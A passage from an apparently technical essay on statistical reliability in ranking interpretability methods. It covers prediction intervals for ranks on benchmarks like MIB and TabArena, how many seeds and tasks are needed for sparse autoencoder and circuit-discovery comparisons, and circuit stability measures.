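$$k = \left\lfloor (N+1)\,\frac{\alpha_{\text{board}}}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The prediction interval runs from the *k*-th smallest lower limit to the *k*-th largest upper limit. It can miss the true rank in three ways: the new task's own confidence interval is wrong, its lower limit falls too low, or its upper limit falls too high. Adding the three probabilities gives

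$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha_{\text{task}} - \alpha_{\text{board}}.$$

The interval says something only if *k* is at least 1. Otherwise there is no observed limit to use, and the interval has to include every rank. This requires

$$\alpha_{\text{board}} \ge \frac{2}{N+1}.$$

With MIB's four tasks, α_board must be at least 40%, so coverage is below 60% once the task-level error is subtracted. An α_board of 10% needs 19 tasks, and 5% needs 39. This limit comes from the chance that the new task is more extreme than any task in the table, so adding tasks lowers it but adding prompts, seeds or models does not.

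Suppose, generously, that MIB's task averages give the true ranks on each task. The prediction intervals with 60% coverage then run from each method's best rank to its worst:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 2 | 1–2 | 3 | 2 | 1–3 |
| EAP (CF) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1 | 1–2 | 2 | 4 | 1–4 |
| EAP (mean) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3–4 |
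| NAP-IG | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| NAP | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A user who only wants to know how badly a method might do can ignore the lower end of the interval. The chance that the new task's upper limit exceeds all *N* observed ones is at most 1/(*N* + 1), so four tasks give a one-sided bound with 80% coverage. Under these assumptions, EAP-IG-inputs would rank third or better on a new task at least 80% of the time.

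Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 44 prediction models on TabArena's 51 datasets. TabArena's ratings put one version of a nearest-neighbours model above five other models, but the prediction intervals place all versions of that model consistently near the bottom. Two of the top models, CAT and REALMLP, have identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CAT's rank is uncertain on most individual datasets, while REALMLP's is precise on some and very uncertain on others. A report should therefore show the intervals for individual tasks alongside the prediction interval.

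The task-level tests in this example use scores from repeated cross-validation, which splits the same data many times. Those scores are not independent, so the intervals for individual datasets are probably too narrow.

### Do the tasks come from one population?

The prediction interval's guarantee depends on the new task coming from the same population as the old ones. A simple check is to hide some tasks, build intervals from the rest and count how often they cover the hidden ones. Neuhof and Benjamini hid 10 of MMLU's 57 subjects and built intervals for 15 models from the other 47. For every model, the intervals covered the hidden subjects at least 45% of the time, as guaranteed at the chosen error levels.

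But they chose the hidden subjects at random, so the hidden and visible subjects are alike by design. The check confirms the method but doesn't confirm the assumption that a user's task will resemble the benchmark's. Hiding a whole kind of task, such as all the mathematics subjects, would be a harder test and closer to what a user with an unusual task faces.

MIB has a natural division to test, between its two well-studied tasks and its two little-studied ones. If all four come from one population, this division should not predict which method wins. Yet EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP (CF) on both well-studied tasks and loses to it on both of the others:

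| Task | Reason for inclusion | CMD lead of EAP-IG-inputs over EAP (CF) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Well studied | 0.0375 |
| Arithmetic | Well studied | 0.0100 |
| MCQA | Little studied | −0.0133 |
| ARC | Little studied | −0.0133 |

A permutation test measures how often a random division would separate the tasks this clearly. There are six ways to label two of the four tasks "well studied", and two of them give a gap between the groups this large, in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. No results on these four tasks could give a lower p-value, so the test can't reject the assumption. Picking this pair of methods after looking at the table weakens the evidence further.

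The same division separates multiple-choice tasks from the rest, so even a significant result could be due to either familiarity or format. If MCQA and ARC are two versions of one task, *N* is 3 and α_board must be at least 50%.

MIB's tasks were chosen deliberately, which is a stronger reason for doubt than the scores are. Its intervals therefore describe what one could conclude if the tasks were a random sample. For a benchmark with many tasks, computing separate intervals for each kind of task could avoid part of the problem. Neuhof and Benjamini do this for 18 tree-based models on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, and three families of models clearly rank highest.

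### Are valid intervals too wide to be useful?

MIB's simultaneous intervals do not establish a ranking, since four of the six methods could have any rank. The intervals are wide because the methods' order differs across the four tasks, and a list of places from first to sixth would hide that uncertainty.

Valid intervals can be narrow. Neuhof and Benjamini computed them for 45 language models from people's choices between pairs of answers, with over 2,000 comparisons per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval contained only rank 1, and the intervals of the next seven models all fell between ranks 2 and 8. About half of the intervals were identical to the less strict ones that the leaderboard's operators publish. On MMLU, the intervals separated clear groups of models in high school macroeconomics but did not separate any models in abstract algebra.

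Mogstad and colleagues found a similar contrast in data on children's chances of moving up the income ladder. The ranks of the 50 most populous US commuting zones had narrow intervals. When the researchers included all the zones, many of which are small and have noisy estimates, the ranking became much less informative.

Researchers can also make intervals narrower without giving up their validity:

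- **Make fewer comparisons.** NAP-IG's p-value against EAP-IG-inputs, 0.0123, fails Holm's threshold among five rivals. It would pass the ordinary one-sided threshold of 0.025 if that had been the only comparison planned.
- **Use a test that fits the data.** Bazylik and colleagues ranked Australian political parties from survey answers. In Greater Melbourne, a test designed for counts put the Greens at exactly fourth, while intervals based on bootstrapped differences ran from 3 to 7.
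- **Accept less certainty, and state it.** Neuhof and Benjamini use an α_board of 50% for their real leaderboards, which guarantees only 45% coverage. In simulations with ten models and 200 measurements each, their intervals at that setting covered about 80% of new tasks, because the guarantee is a worst case.

None of these will help if a method's rank really varies between tasks, as it may for EAP-IG-activations, which ranks first on IOI and fourth on ARC. Someone choosing a method for a new task should then look for similar tasks.

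## How many random seeds a ranking needs

When one method scores slightly higher than another, the lead may be due to chance. Rerunning both methods with new seeds shows how large such chance leads tend to be. The number of reruns needed depends on how large the lead is relative to the noise, and the noise depends on which random choices the seeds control.

### What a seed can change

| Source of randomness | What a new seed changes |
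|---|---|
| Training | The starting weights and data order of an SAE, or of a method that learns which connections to keep |
| Prompt sampling | The prompts used to find or test a circuit, or the texts used to describe a feature |
| Scoring | The features picked for scoring, the classifiers fitted to them, or the answers of a language model acting as judge |

EAP and its variants involve no training, so on fixed prompts they return the same circuit and score for every seed. Getting the same score from five seeds would not show that it is stable, because a different sample of prompts could still change it. Repeating these methods is useful when each run uses a new sample of prompts.

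For SAEs, which steps to repeat depends on the claim. Choosing between two downloadable SAEs requires accounting only for scoring noise. Showing that one SAE *architecture* beats another also requires accounting for training noise, because different training seeds produce different SAEs.

### Rescoring the same SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured both kinds of noise in SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark suite for SAEs. To isolate scoring noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same public SAE for the language model Gemma-2, using a different seed each time. Because the SAE never changed, all the spread in the results came from scoring.

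The suite's evaluations work in different ways:

- **Sparse probing** fits a classifier that sees only a few of the SAE's features and measures its accuracy. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one called sae-probes uses 113.
- **RAVEL** edits features to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether other attributes stay the same.
- **Autointerp** measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description of it.
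- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data with a misleading cue, removes the *N* features most linked to the cue, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the *N* features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers keep working.

| Score | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation (*s*) | Minimum reliable difference |
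|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The noise is 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes, 23% for TPP with 50 features, and 39% for TPP with 10 features.

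Part of the autointerp noise comes from picking 1,000 features at random for each run. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but on a smaller SAE for the same model it stayed at 0.003.

Noise also differs between SAEs. Chanin says it varies by up to about a factor of two, but in the detailed results for SCR with 500 features, the noise varies much more, from 0.007 on an SAE for Llama to 0.060 on one for GPT-2. A researcher working on a new SAE should therefore measure its noise instead of using a published figure.

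### The minimum reliable difference

The last column of the table is the smallest difference between two single scores that would be significant at the 5% level. If two SAEs have the same true score and each measurement has standard deviation σ, the difference between one score from each has variance 2σ². If σ were known, this difference would exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time.

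But σ is estimated from five runs, which leaves four degrees of freedom. The multiplier then comes from the *t*-distribution, which allows for the error in *s*, and rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For SCR with 500 features, this means ignoring any gap below 0.086, which is a quarter of the score itself.

Averaging over *S* seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin gives the formula

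$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S},$$

which works out as 2.27*s* for three seeds and 1.46*s* for five. Chanin instead prints roughly 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, the values one gets by leaving out the √2. Using those lower thresholds would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12% with three seeds and 14% with five.

The formula also applies only when *s* comes from the new runs. If *s* comes from Chanin's five runs instead, it has only four degrees of freedom, so the threshold for five seeds is 1.76*s*.

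The same arithmetic applies to close scores in MIB. EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP-IG-activations by 0.03 in CPR on IOI for GPT-2. That lead between single runs would count as reliable only if five reruns with new prompts gave a standard deviation below about 0.008, or 0.4% of the winning score.

### Retraining the SAE

Training noise can be large even when scoring noise is tiny. To measure training noise, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, an architecture in which each nested subset of features learns to reconstruct the model's activations on its own. The variants differed only in how many subset sizes training sampled at each step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored nine checkpoints from each run, giving 108 values for each of 34 metrics.

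The audit splits each metric's variance into variance between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
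| SCR, top 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Chanin treats a variant share above 0.20 as a clear signal, because simulated noise exceeded that level in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20: four basic measures of how the SAE reconstructs activations and uses its features, the two sae-probes scores in the table, and RAVEL's disentangle score.

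The true number may be slightly different, because the simulation treated all 108 values as independent, although the nine checkpoints from each training run share a seed. A standard *F*-test accounts for this by dividing three times the variant variance by the seed variance. With four variants and three seeds, the ratio must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The sae-probes scores pass, at 10.1 and 8.3. RAVEL's disentangle score reaches only 2.9, for a p-value of about 0.10. A few metrics below Chanin's cut-off also pass, such as TPP with two features at 6.4.

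For SCR with 20 features, the variant share of 0.15 is below the share of about 0.21 expected from training noise alone, so it isn't evidence of a real difference. Noise contributes this much because an average of three seeds still has a third of the variance of a single seed.

For nine of the 34 metrics, each training seed put a different variant first. That sounds damning, but it is what chance often does. If each seed picked one of four variants at random, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%. Here are the numbers of metrics that chance would produce, next to the observed ones:

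| Different winners across three seeds | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 9 |

The winners were therefore somewhat more consistent than chance would produce, although several of the consistent metrics measure nearly the same thing. The variance shares are stronger evidence of the problem than the changing winners because they account for how large the differences are.

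Rescoring the same SAEs is not enough to show that a ranking is stable. When Chanin rescored the same SAE with the sae-probes evaluation, the scores barely changed, but with 16 features the best variant was different for each training seed. Rescoring the SAEs from only one training seed would have made that seed's best variant look like a reliable winner.

### From noise to a number of seeds

The minimum reliable difference protects against false positives, but a study that uses it can still have little chance of finding a real difference. If the true difference equals this minimum, the observed difference will fall below it about half the time. Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% *power*, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size.

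Let δ be the smallest gap worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Applied to Chanin's scoring noise, the rule gives:

| Score | σ | Gap to detect | Runs per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, top 500 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 19 |
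| SCR, top 500, on the Llama SAE | 0.007 | 0.02 | 2 |
| SCR, top 500, on the GPT-2 SAE | 0.060 | 0.02 | 142 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.002 | 0.005 | 3 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.002 | 0.001 | 63 |

A *t*-test that estimates the noise from the same runs needs about one more run per SAE, which matters mainly when few runs are needed. Extra runs also can't fix a bad metric. When Chanin tested SCR with 500 features on synthetic data with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower.

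These counts cover scoring noise only, so they suit a comparison of two existing SAEs. To compare architectures, suppose that a researcher trains *S* SAEs of each kind and scores each one *R* times. With training variance σ_T² and scoring variance σ_E², the variance of an architecture's average score is

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{R}\right).$$

Scoring each SAE more times shrinks only the second term. If training and scoring each had a standard deviation of 0.022, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take 38 SAEs per architecture if each were scored once. Scoring each SAE five times would reduce this to 23, and no amount of scoring would reduce it below 19.

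The cheapest balance depends on the costs. If training one SAE costs *c_T* and scoring it once costs *c_E*, the best number of scorings is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_T\,\sigma_E^2}{c_E\,\sigma_T^2}}.$$

Each Matryoshka SAE in Chanin's panel took about three hours to train on an H100 GPU, and many of the evaluations took 20 to 40 minutes. If training and scoring add equal noise, scoring each SAE two or three times would be about right. Training 23 SAEs for each of four variants would take roughly 280 hours, compared with 36 for Chanin's panel.

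Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs than detecting a small improvement. Chanin also compared two SAE architectures at two levels of sparsity, with one training seed each, and argues that the SAEs differed enough for a single seed to be broadly sufficient. Adding seeds doesn't change the tasks, so a hundred reruns of MIB would not show how its methods rank on a fifth task.

### Shared seeds

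A seed can raise or lower all the methods' scores together if it controls something that affects them all, such as the sample of test prompts. Testing all methods on the same sample then removes some of the noise from the comparison.

If two methods' scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the rule becomes

$$n \approx 15.7\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

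In the SCR example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 19 runs to 10, and a correlation of 0.8 to 4. A paired *t*-test adds about two runs to each number. Pairing reduces the number of runs only if the analysis subtracts one set of scores from the other seed by seed.

Training runs that share a seed number do not necessarily have correlated scores. In Chanin's panel, all four variants used seeds 0, 1 and 2, and most of the variance in SCR with 20 features came from the training seed. If each seed had raised or lowered all four scores together, the variants would have ranked similarly from seed to seed. Instead, the average rank correlation between seeds was −0.33, which with four variants is compatible with random orders. Pairing the runs by seed would therefore probably have helped little.

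### Comparing every pair of methods

The rule so far assumes one planned comparison, but MIB's six methods form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 37%.

Dividing the 5% equally among the tests, known as the *Bonferroni correction*, brings the chance back down to 5% but requires more runs:

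| Comparisons | Multiplier in place of 15.7 | Runs per method in the SCR example |
|---|---|---|
| One planned pair | 15.7 | 19 |
| One named method against five rivals | 23.4 | 29 |
| All 15 pairs | 28.5 | 35 |

Holm's procedure, which the pairwise rank intervals use, needs slightly fewer seeds. The middle row applies only if the researcher names the method before seeing the scores. If the researcher picks the winner afterwards and tests it against its rivals, the correction has to cover all 15 pairs.

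### When the noise estimate is itself noisy

Every calculation above depends on σ, which a few runs measure badly. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for σ, assuming normally distributed scores, and what it does to the estimate of 19 runs:

| Runs used to estimate σ | Plausible range of σ | Plausible number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52*s* to 6.3*s* | 6 to 751 |
| 5 | 0.60*s* to 2.9*s* | 7 to 157 |
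| 10 | 0.69*s* to 1.8*s* | 9 to 64 |
| 20 | 0.76*s* to 1.5*s* | 11 to 41 |

Chanin's estimate of 19 for SCR is based on five runs, so it is little more than an order-of-magnitude figure. The Matryoshka panel uses three training seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variance, and Chanin warns against relying on the exact share attributed to each source.

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem earlier, because their training runs take a lot of compute and vary widely between seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation, then more runs than the power calculation requires. It also recommends Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, over a bootstrap test. For studies with only a few runs per task, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the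 Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting intervals computed by resampling the runs within each task, instead of a single average.

Twenty pilot runs are feasible for rescoring an SAE or rerunning EAP on new prompts, but often not for training large SAEs. A paper with fewer runs can still report every seed's score and the smallest difference those runs could have detected.

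### Unstable circuits and unstable rankings

Studies of circuit discovery usually measure how much the circuit changes between runs, rather than how much the ranking of methods changes. Méloux and colleagues measured both the circuits and their scores. Besides IOI, they used subject-verb agreement, where a model chooses the verb form that fits a noun, and Greater-Than, where it completes a date with a later year. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions.

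For each of eight model-task pairs, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts and reran EAP-IG on each sample. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also calculated each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which its output differed from the full model's. Five of the eight results show how loosely the two are related:

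| Task and model | Mean Jaccard index | Mean error | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.024 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.050 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.022 |

GPT-2's circuit for subject-verb agreement was the same in every sample, yet its error varied by 0.022. That variation must come from the prompts used for scoring. Llama Instruct's circuits for Greater-Than shared only a third of their connections, and their error varied by almost the same amount, 0.024.

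Méloux and colleagues also varied the method's settings, testing seven versions of EAP and related methods on Greater-Than with Llama Instruct. Six had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but one of those six circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The six would be nearly tied in a ranking by error, regardless of which connections their circuits contained.

They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and most of the circuits they report for it contain a single connection.

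Stability also varied with the kind of resampling. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, but on the five model-task pairs that had all three tests, the averages were in the same order, at 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which may make circuits look less stable than full-size fresh samples would.

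The stability under paraphrasing seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates activate different circuits. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, whereas Méloux and colleagues first averaged importance scores over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between prompts.

Wu and colleagues also developed CEAP, a version of EAP-IG that makes circuits more stable. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each of its steps between the two prompts, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the connection's activation moved in that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits on four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness, so a leaderboard that uses only faithfulness would not show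 this improvement.

Averaging faithfulness ratios over prompts could make a method look noisier than it is, because the average can depend on a few odd prompts. In their results, one circuit had an unfaithfulness (the distance of faithfulness from its ideal value of 1) of 0.27 with 31 connections, but about 80 at a larger size. Such values tend to occur when the full model barely distinguishes the two answers, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Averaging the numerator and denominator over prompts before dividing avoids most of the problem.

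Even circuits with perfect scores can be very different. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two circuits that could perform IOI with every other connection set to zero. Their search penalised the second circuit for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. Their Jaccard index was 4.1%, about twice what two random circuits of those sizes would have. Because the search was designed to avoid overlap, the result doesn't show that an ordinary rerun would find circuits this different.

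Similarly, Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the features learned from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. A ranking by reconstruction error could then be highly repeatable even though the individual features change from seed to seed.

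Conversely, a ranking can change even when each method's output stays the same. In Chanin's first test, the SAE stayed identical while its TPP score with ten features varied by 39% of the mean. Two fixed SAEs with similar scores could easily swap places from one evaluation to the next. Two circuit methods could also swap places if each always found the same circuit but their faithfulness scores differed by less than the noise from the test prompts.

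Measuring the overlap between circuits is therefore no substitute for measuring how stable the ranks are. Researchers who rank methods should rerun *all* of them on each new sample of prompts and report how often each pair changes order. Those who interpret a particular circuit should also report the Jaccard index, because readers will take the circuit's individual connections seriously.

### Ranking features and ranking SAEs

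The same distinction affects autointerp scores, which researchers use both to pick individual features and to compare whole SAEs. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the evaluation procedure. They took SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features in each experiment, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

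- the random draw of example texts that activate a feature
- the collection of texts (general web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the language model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description

They used four scores. *Simulation* compares predicted and actual activations word by word. *Detection* tests whether a judge can tell activating texts from others, and *fuzzing* tests whether it can tell which marked words activate the feature. *Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only for the described concept.

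To measure reliability, they used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. Near 0, a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus:

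| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

New wording changed most scores little, but a new draw of examples changed the ranking of features almost completely. Low reliability between text collections is harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code may really be clearer in code than in Wikipedia. That explanation is weaker for the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, yet the ten best features by simulation score on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

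van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE's architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples alone explained 59% of the variance and architecture less than 7%. They conclude that a comparison of two architectures based on one collection and one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to the architecture.

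This conclusion is too strong for comparisons within one paper. The variance shares describe the scores of single features, while a comparison of SAEs uses averages over hundreds of features. If the random noise in each feature's score is independent, averaging over 1,000 features reduces it to about 3% of its size for one feature. This explains how Chanin could find a standard deviation of only 0.004 for an SAE's autointerp score when the scores of individual features are so unreliable.

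One of their comparisons, on Pythia, supports this. The simulation scores of the Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations. With 250 independent features per SAE, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.09, so the choice of features and examples is unlikely to explain it. The training seed still could. The difference was also much smaller on fuzzing (0.01) and purity (0.10).

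Averaging does not remove a shift that affects all features together. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts. Two papers that used different collections could easily report a difference of that size between equally good SAEs. Scoring both SAEs on the same texts avoids most of this problem.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check* that repeats the evaluation, by default with new draws of examples. To pass, a score needs an ICC of at least 0.5, and the top *k* features of different runs must overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap requirement is very weak. Two random sets of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so a score could meet it with an average of less than one shared feature in its top ten.

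The check also tests the ranking of features. To test a ranking of SAEs, researchers can calculate the same ICC using each SAE's average score instead of a feature's score. If the claim is about architectures, the calculation uses new training seeds as well as new draws.

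## How many tasks a ranking needs

Rerunning methods with new seeds compares them more precisely on the tasks tested. A claim that one method is better in general also needs enough tasks, however many seeds are run. The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how much one method's lead over another varies from task to task.

### Task variance and seed variance

Suppose methods A and B each run on *T* tasks with *S* seeds per task. A's lead over B on task *t* with seed *r* is

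$$D_{tr} = \delta + u_t + e_{tr}.$$

Here δ is A's average lead over the whole population of tasks. The term *u_t* is the difference between the lead on task *t* and δ, and its variance across tasks is σ²_task. The term *e_tr* is the noise in one run of the comparison, with variance σ²_seed. The table's mean lead averages *T* independent values of *u* and *TS* independent values of *e*, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{TS}.$$

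The number of seeds appears only in the second part. As an example, suppose *u* and *e* both have a standard deviation of 0.17. The value for *u* is roughly the spread of EAP-IG-inputs' CPR lead over EAP-IG-activations across MIB's four tasks. The value for *e* is an assumption, because MIB has no repeated runs.

| Tasks | Seeds per task | Runs per method | Task part | Seed part | Standard error of the lead |
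|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.0072 | 0.0014 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.0072 | 0.0001 | 0.085 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.054 |

Eight runs on eight tasks are as precise as 400 runs on four.

In *GRAPHNETZ*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) benchmarked graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked objects. They trained four architectures with ten seeds each on three networks of scientific papers. An architecture called GCN beat the Graph Transformer by 1.7 percentage points on one network and 3.0 on another, but lost by 1.7 on the third. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, so more seeds would only confirm that the ranking depends on the task.

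For a fixed number of runs, using one seed on each of many tasks always gives the smallest variance. But adding a task takes more work than adding a seed. In circuit discovery, someone has to write the prompts and counterfactuals and check that the model can do the task. The best number of seeds per task follows the same formula as the best number of scorings per SAE, with tasks in place of training runs and seeds in place of scorings. If the variance between tasks equals the variance between seeds, and adding a task takes as many resources as 25 runs, the formula gives five seeds per task.

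A researcher can test a lead without separating the seed variance from the task variance. If *s* is the standard deviation of the *T* task-average leads, *s*/√*T* estimates the full standard error, because those averages already include the seed noise. Separating the variances helps the researcher decide whether to add seeds or tasks.

### From variance to a number of tasks

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 prediction problems on tables that contain text, derives how often a benchmark puts two methods in the right order. If the leads on single tasks are normally distributed with mean δ and standard deviation *s*, the probability is

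$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|\sqrt{T}}{s}\right).$$

Getting the order right takes fewer tasks than proving it with a significance test. The last column uses the usual 80% power and 5% level for one planned comparison:

| True lead as a multiple of *s* | Tasks for the right order 95% of the time | Tasks for a significant result 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 32 |
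| 0.25 | 44 | 126 |

A *t*-test needs about two more tasks than the last column shows.

In MIB, EAP-IG-inputs' average lead over EAP-IG-activations is 1.25 times *s* on CPR and 0.41 times *s* on CMD. At those ratios, a new study would need about 7 tasks to confirm the CPR lead and about 48 to confirm the CMD lead. These counts are very uncertain because *s* is estimated from only four tasks. The 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, so confirming the CMD lead could take anywhere from about 15 to more than 600 tasks.

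### The smallest possible p-value

Some tables have too few tasks to give a significant result, whatever the scores are. A sign test counts the tasks on which method A beats method B and compares that count with what fair coin tosses would give. The two-sided p-value is smallest when one method wins all *T* tasks, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^*T* if the methods are equally good.

| Tasks | Smallest p-value | What a clean sweep could establish at the 5% level |
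|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | Nothing |
| 5 | 0.063 | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.031 | One planned comparison |
| 8 | 0.008 | One named method against each of five rivals |
| 10 | 0.002 | The order of all 15 pairs among six methods |

The last two rows allow for multiple tests with a Bonferroni correction.

Six tasks can give a significant result only if one method wins on all of them. With one loss the minimum is nine tasks, and with two losses it is twelve. A method that wins on 80% of the tasks in the population would win all six only 26% of the time. It would need 20 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result.

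The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the leads. It ranks the leads by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks that favour each method. Its smallest possible p-value, reached when one method wins on every task, is still the same as the sign test's. da Costa and Modenesi note that the same limit applies to seeds. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.063, or 0.375 after correcting for the six pairs among four methods. They used ten seeds, which lowers the corrected minimum to 0.012.

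A *t*-test can go below these limits, but only because it assumes normally distributed leads.

### Eleven columns from four tasks

On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP-IG-activations in nine of MIB's eleven columns, loses in one (ARC Easy on Gemma) and ties in one (IOI on Qwen). A sign test that leaves out the tie gives a p-value of 22/1,024, or about 0.02. The Wilcoxon test gives 0.014.

Both tests assume that the columns are independent, but they come from only four tasks. Averaging the columns within each task gives these leads:

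| Task | Columns | Average CPR lead |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.01 |
| MCQA | 3 | 0.24 |
| ARC | 3 | 0.17 |

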